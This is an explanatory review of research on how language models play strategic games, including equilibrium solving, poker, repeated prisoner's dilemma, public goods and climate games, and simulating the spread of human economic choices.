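Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, tables of random payoffs with no story or familiar name. They asked it to write a probability for every option of both players in a fixed, machine-readable format. The model answered each game four times, and the researchers counted its best answer.

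In the researchers' tests, the model handled named textbook games well but solved only 34% of unlabelled games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The table compares the model with two simple rules and a version that the researchers trained on solved games.

| | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of four answers | 34% | 18% | 2% |
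| Choose all options equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Choose the option with the least bad worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Trained model, best of four answers | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Trained model, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% |

The worst-case rule does well because many small games do not require players to randomize. In about two-thirds of random 2×2 games, the rule leads both players to an equilibrium. The original model must therefore have failed on many games where it only had to pick one option for each player.

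Putting three solved examples in the prompt cut the model's success rate on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model copied the pattern of the examples instead of working out a method.

Training helped much more. The trained model had seen solutions only to 2×2 and 3×3 games, yet its success on 5×5 games rose from 2% to 61%. However, its first answers were right only 33% of the time, which is not far above the worst-case rule's score. Another form of training rewarded low exploitability without showing any solutions. It averaged 37% on 5×5 games, but its three runs ranged from 14% to 58%.

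The model trained on solutions succeeded on only about 1% of 12×12 games. To test whether the size of the table caused the failures, the researchers hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding options that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved 95% of these, but only 6% when the added rows and columns held random payoffs. The model could therefore handle a large table if only a few options were worth considering.

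These results come from a small model answering in a strict format, so they do not show what frontier reasoning models can do. The format alone can make a capable model fail. Qwen3-32B scored 99% on TMGBench, but here it gave a valid answer only 8% of the time and solved at most 4% of the games at any size.

### Newly generated card games

The best evidence on frontier models comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a program that invents two-player betting games. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight. The players bet, and each may then peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. After a second round of betting, further rules can let players bluff or swap a card. A pair of jacks earns a bonus, and every king loses the player points. A model is very unlikely to have seen such a game in training.

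Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. Each pair of models played under the same conditions twice, swapping seats so neither benefited from a better position. Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September.

The researchers calculated an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. No player can beat an equilibrium strategy on average across both seats, so the best possible result is to break even. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

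They also scored individual decisions by regret, as Binz and Schulz did for gambles, assuming the rest of the deal follows the equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The frontier models together had zero regret in 98% of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third. For the weakest group, the share fell from 89% to 69%.

Models differ most in games that are too large to solve exactly. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game across all 50 games, but 5.6 in the eight hardest. Near-perfect play in the smaller games therefore does not show that models play the larger ones nearly perfectly. Their play in the smaller games is still a much stronger result than anything in GTBench, and they could not have memorised those games.

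The ranking also held outside these 50 games. The researchers predicted how models would do on ten new games before any matches, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The combined results of six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation, put the models in almost the same order. Knowledge of poker alone therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking.

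### Good play against a weak opponent

An equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone in a zero-sum game, but it does not win the most from a weak opponent. In one of the generated games, played with a jack, a queen and a king, GPT-6 Astra worked out that a player with the jack should bluff 9/13 of the time. Llama 3.3 70B called every bet when it held the queen, so each of Astra's bluffs against it lost six chips. Astra ranked first overall, but in this game it did worse than the average model.

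GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium but always folded the queen. That was the right choice against these opponents, who almost never bluffed, though it would be a weakness against a player who did.

The models had no memory of earlier deals, so they could not learn an opponent's habits. To test whether they could use such knowledge, Shadarevian and colleagues had them play against fixed strategies written as computer programs. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when the program was hidden and about 1 when it could read the program, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. Frontier models can exploit a weakness once somebody describes it, but they have little chance to discover it in a single deal.

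No people played these games, so the results compare models with perfect play and with each other, but not with human players.

### Knowing the odds without playing them

Many equilibria require a player to be unpredictable, and models have difficulty with this. Shadarevian and colleagues tested models on decisions where the equilibrium strategy is to randomize between actions, giving each model the same prompt ten times per decision. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. Even so, an opponent who knew its strategy could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal.

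Predictability can be more expensive in other games. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a game that researchers had already tried on people. In one version, the prizes are:

| | Column player chooses Left | Column player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses Top** | Row $80, column $10 | Row $10, column $20 |
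| **Row player chooses Bottom** | Row $10, column $20 | Row $20, column $10 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top only half the time, despite the $80 prize. The row player's mix has to make Left and Right equally good for the column player, whose prizes do not depend on the $80. The column player chooses Left only one time in eight, so the row player earns $18.75 on average. If the row player always chooses Top, the column player can always choose Right and hold them to $10.

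In the original experiment, 96% of people chose Top. The six models chose it in 95–99.7% of their answers when they reasoned first, so they departed from the equilibrium almost exactly as people did. Top could still be the better choice against a careless opponent, because it pays more than Bottom whenever the column player chooses Left more than one time in eight.

Foster also read a sample of the models' reasoning, which helps explain their choices. In every sampled answer, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single option. In one, Gemma wrote that the equilibrium amounted to flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one."

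Foster then removed the opponent and told the models to choose an option with a stated probability, such as 1/3. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always chose the likelier option. When shown their previous choices, several of them alternated or filled quotas, which is also predictable.

A tool that supplied random numbers largely solved this problem, cutting the average error in following the stated probabilities from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. But in the game itself, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Haiku nearly always did, while Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions in the versions with the larger prizes. With the tool available, an informed opponent could still earn roughly 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but made no reliable gain against the other two, Haiku and Luna.

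Asking a model to be unpredictable is unlikely to work, so a company that wants a model to pick expense claims for random audits should set the probabilities itself and have ordinary software draw the random numbers.

### Poker against a superhuman program

Poker is a familiar game, but it has far too many possible situations to memorise. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had models play two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can bet all their chips at any time. The opponent was GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program that plays close to an equilibrium.

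Each model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the effect of luck from the results. The results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start every hand.

| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
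| A player who always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| A player who acts at random | −284.9 |

With a $2 big blind, GPT-5.3 would have lost $32 per 100 hands. GPT-4 would have done much better by folding every hand. The table dates from March 2026 and does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI at about the same rate as Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. Slumbot lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022, although GTO Wizard AI may have improved between the two tests. Provost and colleagues note that strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but that figure does not come from matches against GTO Wizard AI, so it does not measure how far the models are from professional level.

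Some of the models' mistakes were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2% of cases. Its betting was also predictable. When the opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold.

The losses in the table do not reflect this predictability, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. A model loses to it by making moves that are bad against an equilibrium player, but not by making a good move too often. The loss of 16 big blinds therefore does not measure GPT-5.3's exploitability, since an opponent who studied its habits could probably win more.

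### Poker styles and contests between models

Models also differ in how they play poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) had six models play six-player Texas Hold'em. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put money into about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 18–23%. These differences were stable over 30 sessions of 100 hands each.

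Most models kept their style when the six played each other, but GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini became more cautious. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%, where an equal share would be about 17%. Winning more hands doesn't necessarily mean making more profit, because a player who enters more hands usually wins more of them but also pays for more losing ones.

The researchers then raised the big blind from 10 to as much as 200 chips while each player still started with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising before the shared cards appeared, and Gemini's play hardly changed.

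Rong and colleagues describe these patterns as risk preferences. But a model that enters many hands may have a preference for risk or may rate more hands as profitable, and these explanations are harder to tell apart in poker than in gambles with stated odds. No humans played in these games, so the study does not show whether GPT-5.4 was aggressive by human standards.

Other contests aim to find the strongest model. Kaggle's Game Arena began with chess, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced the addition of two-player Texas Hold'em, with the final leaderboard due on 4 February 2026, and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. Every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches for the chess rankings, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. That many matches can reveal large differences in skill but not small ones. If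 two equally good players played 100 matches without draws, one of them would win at least 55 about 37% of the time.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* has 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day tournament of nine models, though most of the leading models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

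These contests rank models only against each other, so the winner could still lose to a good amateur. To compare a model with human players, the organisers would need to have it play people of known strength over enough hands for skill to outweigh luck.

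## Do models cooperate and adapt over repeated rounds?

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can both gain by cooperating, unlike poker players, who have no reason to help each other. In a single round, each player still scores higher by defecting. That changes when the same players meet again, because defecting in one round may lead the other player to stop cooperating in later ones.

### When cooperation pays

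The payoffs are still $5 for defecting alone, $3 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and $0 for cooperating alone. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both players use *grim trigger*, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever.

If you defect now, you gain $2, because you earn $5 instead of $3. But you then earn $1 instead of $3 in every later round, a loss of $2 each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

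2 ≤ 2 × δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

If δ is 0.9, you can expect nine more rounds, so defecting gains $2 now and costs $18 later. If δ is 0.25, defecting costs only about 67 cents later. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so when δ is below one half, no threat can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round. Milder punishments require a higher δ. *Tit-for-tat* copies the other player's last move, so if you defect once and then go back to cooperating, you lose $3 in the next round. That deters you only if δ is at least 2/3.

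These conditions make cooperation possible, but they do not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the odds.

In theory, players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate. In round ten of ten, cooperating can't influence later rounds, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If both players expect defection in round ten, cooperating in round nine can't change what happens next, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this *backward induction*, and people follow it only partly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts people's usual cooperation rate in a known final round at 10–20%.

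Defecting from the start is not always best, though. Against a grim-trigger player, you earn the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. The last round is the only one in which a selfish player should defect whatever they believe about the other player.

If a model cooperates more than a selfish player should, there are three obvious explanations. It may prefer cooperation, for example because it gives weight to the other player's payoff. It may misjudge how long the game lasts, treating a ten-round game as endless. Or it may repeat the same choice whatever the other player does.

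### GPT-4 as an unforgiving partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 144 two-player games of ten rounds each. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all now long outdated. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour.

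GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.80 in games where the players want to match each other but prefer different options. These scores are hard to compare because they depend partly on the payoffs. For example, two players who always cooperate would score 0.80 in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers studied most closely.

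GPT-4's play against simple programs is more informative. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after that defection, so its cooperation depended on its partner's play, although it changed its own play only once. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again.

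GPT-4 did worse at a coordination game called "Battle of the Sexes". A couple choose separately between football and ballet. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often end up taking turns, which gives each player an average of 8.5 points a round. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time against a program that alternated between the two, so they matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5.

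When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five but did not use the prediction when choosing its own move. It predicted correctly from round three when it was only watching the game. Asking it to predict first and then choose, a method the researchers call "social chain-of-thought", made it take turns from round five.

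The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this prompt. In Battle of the Sexes, the prompt improved coordination and raised people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not reliably change people's scores. People were also more likely to believe that the prompted version was human. Nobody played against another person, so the trial does not show how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

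Some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

### A hundred rounds with a random partner

Ten rounds may be too few to show whether a model adapts. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with questions about its rules and history, and the models answered most questions with 80–100% accuracy.

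Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, but less than 30% of the time with other partners. Llama 2 mostly defected against hostile partners and switched to cooperation when the partner cooperated more than about 60–70% of the time. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. The researchers conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as people, but the human figures come from earlier experiments in which people played each other.

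Cooperating with these programs earned less than defecting, although the models had no way of knowing that at first. The programs chose at random, so they never retaliated. With the dollar payoffs above, defecting against a partner that cooperates 80% of the time earns an average of $4.20 a round, while cooperating earns $2.40.

Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history of the game, it drifted back to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. The partner and the payoffs were the same in both cases, so a preference for cooperation cannot by itself explain the difference. Llama 2 seems to have lost track of its partner's behavior when the history was long. The length of the history did not change how Llama 3 and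 GPT-3.5 behaved.

### Do newer models notice the last round?

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

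Five models played games that they were told would last either at least ten rounds or exactly ten. With no known end, all five cooperated in every round. With a known end, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four never defected. A failure to update on the partner's moves cannot explain why those four kept cooperating, because defecting in the last round yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does. They either preferred to cooperate or overlooked that the partner could not retaliate after the last round.

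In another test, the researchers told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. They asked what each model would do in the first round and after each possible result. The probability did not affect Claude's or Llama's choices.

This counts only weakly against the models, because the chance of another round never fell below one half, so the theory allowed cooperation throughout. Llama used grim trigger, which is an equilibrium strategy at all four probabilities. Claude's strategy was easier to exploit. It defected only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, so it went back to cooperating after mutual defection. A partner who always defects therefore earns 5, then 1, then 5 again. If the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, the first two rounds of constant defection are worth 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, compared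 with 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 for cooperating. A test with a 70% chance of ending would be more informative, because selfish players could then no longer sustain cooperation.

The models' goals were also unclear. When Pal and colleagues told Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to maximise their own points, the models switched to defecting almost all the time. Their cooperation therefore depended on their instructions. They probably overcorrected, because a selfish player should often cooperate in a long game with a partner who reciprocates.

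Affonso tested 25 models on ten-round games in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows results for three of the models in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

| | First round | Last round | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

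Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games until round nine and never in round ten, so it had not misread the number of rounds. It seems to have cooperated in order to earn more points. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly responded to its partners, so a failure to adapt does not explain its behaviour. Affonso suggests that it valued cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have used backward induction (reasoning back from the last round). Telling the model that only its own points counted would help to distinguish these explanations.

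Cooperation varied greatly between models from the same company. It rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so not all of OpenAI's newer models showed this drop. The rates are also not directly comparable, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, while the others also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less if it meets more defectors.

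The results for Llama 3.3 70B depend heavily on the method. The model always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test, but only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated in Affonso's. Pal and colleagues described a single previous round and used settings that made the answers nearly deterministic, while Affonso showed the full history, allowed more randomness and combined several games. Neither figure is a safe measure of the model's general tendency to cooperate.

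Researchers also have to tell a model when the game will end before they judge how it plays the last round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point, because the models had never been told which round was last.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

GPT-5's last-round defection fits a broader claim that models that reason more cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with a public goods game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally.

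Players also chose between two groups each round. In one, they could spend a token to give another player one token or take three away from them. In the human experiment that the study follows, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Players giving 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Without long reasoning** | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
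| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. The o1-mini players earned about 40 tokens a round, the same as if nobody had contributed. GPT-4o's players earned 48, and players would have earned 52 if everyone had contributed everything.

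But o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The evidence is also limited, since o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each had only one run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference could be due to the company's training methods.

No direct replication with 2026 models appears to exist, but Affonso's data include a closer comparison, of the same models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39–40% of the time in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Across all 25 models, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability. Reasoning can help a model identify selfish play as the higher-scoring strategy, but it does not reliably make the model play selfishly.

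Newer reasoning models also seem to adapt well to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that a partner's strategy affected the choices of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 more than those of models without reasoning. The three models still differed in the last round. In a control game where cooperating was plainly best, they cooperated every time, while the models without reasoning made mistakes.

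The public goods study doesn't show why the other models contributed so much, because its prompts gave them no goal. Llama's explanation for one full contribution was partly that raising the project's earnings would raise its own. But a player in a group of seven gets back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Some contributions that look generous may therefore come from miscalculating the return.

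### A shared target and a risk of disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to study collective action on climate change. Arithmetic, generosity and caution are easier to separate in this game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known risk that everyone loses everything.

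An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units unless disaster strikes. At a 10% risk, that is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 units on average, so players do better by not contributing. At a 90% risk, it is worth only 4. Reaching the target gives the higher average payoff when the risk is above 50%.

When people played by the same rules in 2008, half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each of five models play at 11 levels of risk. In another test, they told each model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average total contribution per player.

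| | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk, told only own cash matters | 10% risk, same instruction | 90% risk, same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

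With the standard instructions, every model except Grok contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Extreme caution could explain this, since a player unwilling to risk ending up with nothing might contribute 20 units to remove even a 10% risk.

The contributions at zero risk are much stranger. With no disaster to prevent, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, so concern for the other players cannot explain it. Mistakes about how long the game will last or what the others will do cannot explain it either, because contributing loses money in every case.

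The prompt is a more likely explanation. It stated that the group "must" reach the target and never gave the player a goal. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones changed little, but adding a goal cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk almost to nothing. The models may have treated reaching the target as the task. However, the added instruction also told them to be selfish, so the experiment cannot show whether they contributed less because the goal was clear or because it was selfish.

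Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk to an equal share at 90%. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna usually identified whether contributing or keeping the money had the higher average payoff. But with the standard instructions, their contributions did not match their answers. GPT-4 had similarly predicted its partner's moves without acting on those predictions.

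### Do models adjust to their partners?

Huynh and colleagues' results are more mixed than their study's title, which suggests that the models did not adapt at all. They put one model in a group with five programs that either all contributed 0 every round or all contributed 4. The model's best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, because the group cannot reach the target in the first case and will reach it without the model's help in the second.

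No model did that, but a model would have needed time to learn how its partners played. If its partners give nothing, a player who contributes 2 a round can't be sure that the target is out of reach until after round six. The fairest test is therefore how much a model contributed once the result was settled.

| Units contributed after the result was settled | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
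|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped contributing, so a failure to update cannot explain their behaviour in general. Qwen and Grok kept contributing with nothing to gain. They may have miscalculated the pool, because the prompt listed every contribution but not the total. In a wider comparison of partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk explained at most 5%.

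All five are fairly cheap models that a company might run in large numbers, and Qwen and Grok answered without extended reasoning. The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

Groups that contribute exactly the required amount are also fragile. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time, but five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen did so in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its money. At a 90% risk, withholding the last contribution saves 2 units but puts about 20 in danger, whereas a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting in the last round.

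Withholding money can still look successful, because the player who contributes least always ends up with at least as much as anyone else in the group. Huynh and colleagues simulated players in a single group copying whichever model was earning more. Qwen became the most common model, and at a 90% risk the simulated groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30 players who mixed between groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. A company that compares its agents only with their own teammates could therefore keep the ones that make their teams fail.

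## Can models reproduce the range of choices that people make?

The mixed groups in the climate game showed that one unusual member can change the outcome for the whole group. Human groups are also mixed, so a simulated population needs to reproduce the variety of people's choices as well as their most common choice.

### How a model can look more human than people

Suppose some people each receive a $100 bonus. Half of them save none of it, 30% save half and 20% save it all (these figures are invented). In Mei and colleagues' "Turing test", a model wins if its answer is more common among people than that of a randomly drawn person. Saxena and colleagues calculate the win rate exactly:

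win rate = sum over pairs of answers of (model's share of the first answer × people's share of the second), counting only pairs where the first answer is more common among people

Ties don't count as wins. A model that always saves nothing wins whenever the person drawn saved something, which is 50% of the time. People drawn from the same population win only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 31% of the time, so the model looks "more human than humans" even though its choices never vary.

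On any question, a model gets the highest possible win rate by always giving the most common answer. That maximum is lower when people agree more. If 90% of people saved nothing, no model could win more than 10% of the time, so a low win rate can reflect agreement among people rather than a bad model.

The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of answers. It measures how far you would have to move the model's answers, on average, to turn them into people's answers. (Formally, it is the area between two curves that show what share of answers fall at or below each amount.) If the model always saves nothing, 30% of its answers have to move by $50 and 20% by $100:

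0.3 × $50 + 0.2 × $100 = $35

Saxena and colleagues divide the result by the range of possible answers, which gives 35% here. A perfect match scores zero.

| Model's behaviour | Win rate | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always saves nothing | 50% | 35% |
| Always saves half | 20% | 35% |
| Picks each option equally often | 23% | 15% |
| Varies exactly as people do | 31% | 0% |

A model that picks answers at random gets a smaller distance from the distribution of people's choices than one that always gives people's most common answer. A small distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance for random picking.

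The Wasserstein distance only works if the answers have an order. For unordered answers, such as "save it" and "pay off debts", the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over answers of people's share × log₂(people's share / model's share)

The score, where lower is better, becomes very large when a model never gives an answer that some people give. To keep it finite, Saxena and colleagues mix into every distribution a 1% share spread evenly over all the answers. With this adjustment, a model that always saves nothing in the savings example scores 2.65, and one that picks each answer equally often scores 0.10.

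### Spending an unexpected raise

Saxena and colleagues used these measures in November 2026 to compare 10 decision models and eight ordinary language models with people. They focused on four leading decision models: Jev, Mammoth, D1 Ultra and Perplexity's decision model. The language models included GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The first test used a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which households say what they would do if their income turned out 10% higher or lower than expected. They choose from seven answers, such as saving some of the money and spending the rest. The researchers picked 1,000 real households and gave the models a description of each, including age, education, state and income bracket.

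| | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|
| Four leading decision models | 0.24–0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon | 0.55 |
| Even split over the seven answers | 0.66 |
| Other language models | 1.22–2.47 |

Most of the language models did worse than an even split, even though they had 1,000 different households to imitate. Telling models to act like a human did not change the overall result. On the win rate, neither the leading decision models nor the language models had a consistent advantage. In 36 comparisons between one of each, the decision model won six, the language model won seven, and 23 showed no significant difference.

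### The bomb risk game and four others

The second test used five economic games with Mei and colleagues' human data. Four of them are the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The fifth is the bomb risk game, with its 100 boxes and one hidden bomb. If each box pays $1, opening *k* boxes has an expected value of

*k* × (100 − *k*) / 100

The player's expected winnings are highest at 50 boxes, which give an even chance of $50. A more cautious player should stop earlier. For example, a player whose utility is the square root of their winnings maximises √*k* × (100 − *k*) / 100 by opening 33 boxes. Under expected utility theory, the number of boxes a player opens therefore indicates their attitude to risk, and the spread of numbers shows how much attitudes vary in a population. A model that opens 50 boxes every time can only stand in for the population's risk-neutral members.

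Decision models need a list of options, so the researchers divided the possible answers in every game into ten ranges. Someone who opens 49 boxes falls in a different range from someone who opens 50, although the two behave almost identically. This split makes little difference to the Wasserstein distance, but it can turn a win into a loss in the Turing test.

Leading decision models matched the variety of people's choices better than language models did, with a significantly lower Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons. Language models were better at giving the typical answer. Their win rate was 5 to 29 percentage points higher in every comparison, and several had a higher win rate than people.

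The decision models' success is less impressive when compared with an even split across the options. Saxena and colleagues call this a strong baseline because people's answers were sometimes spread almost evenly. The best of the four models, Perplexity's, was closer to people's answers than an even split was, but by only 2.4% of the range. Jev was further away than an even split, by 2.5% or 7.2% depending on how it gave its answers. The four models' win rates were 4 to 9 points higher than an even split's, so they were not simply answering at random. But anyone simulating these games could have matched the spread of people's answers about as well without a model.

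### Choosing between two jobs

The third test used real decisions from an experiment by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais. People applying for a call-centre job chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. The two jobs involved the same work, and the researchers varied the pay.

Suppose 80% of applicants prefer to work from home at equal pay, 50% still do if it pays $2 an hour less, and 20% do if it pays $4 less. A model might always choose to work from home until the pay cut reaches $2, and never after that. It switches at the pay cut that half of applicants would accept, but an employer who relied on it would expect nobody to accept a $3 cut, when about a third of applicants would.

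Most language models behaved roughly like this, switching abruptly from one job to the other, whereas the leading decision models switched gradually, as people did. The Wasserstein distance averaged $1.14 per hour for the best decision model and $1.55 per hour for the best language model.

These figures leave out the variation in human choices that comes from inattention. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25–30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random, and Saxena and colleagues removed this effect before comparing the curves. Nearly all the models showed almost no inattention. If 28% of people choose at random, about 14% will pick the worse job however bad it is, and a population simulated with attentive models will not include them.

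### Why decision models vary more

The way the models answer may explain much of the difference. A decision model reports a probability for every option, while a language model gives one answer at a time and may keep repeating it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tested both ways. As a decision model, it matched the survey about as well as the four leaders, but as a language model its KL divergence was about 1.6. Reading the probabilities directly from the other language models would be a useful further test.

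A decision model's probabilities can match the spread of human answers even when the two have different causes. If the model gives "save half" a probability of 0.3, that may reflect uncertainty about which answer is best, whereas the 30% of people who choose "save half" may be quite sure of their choice.

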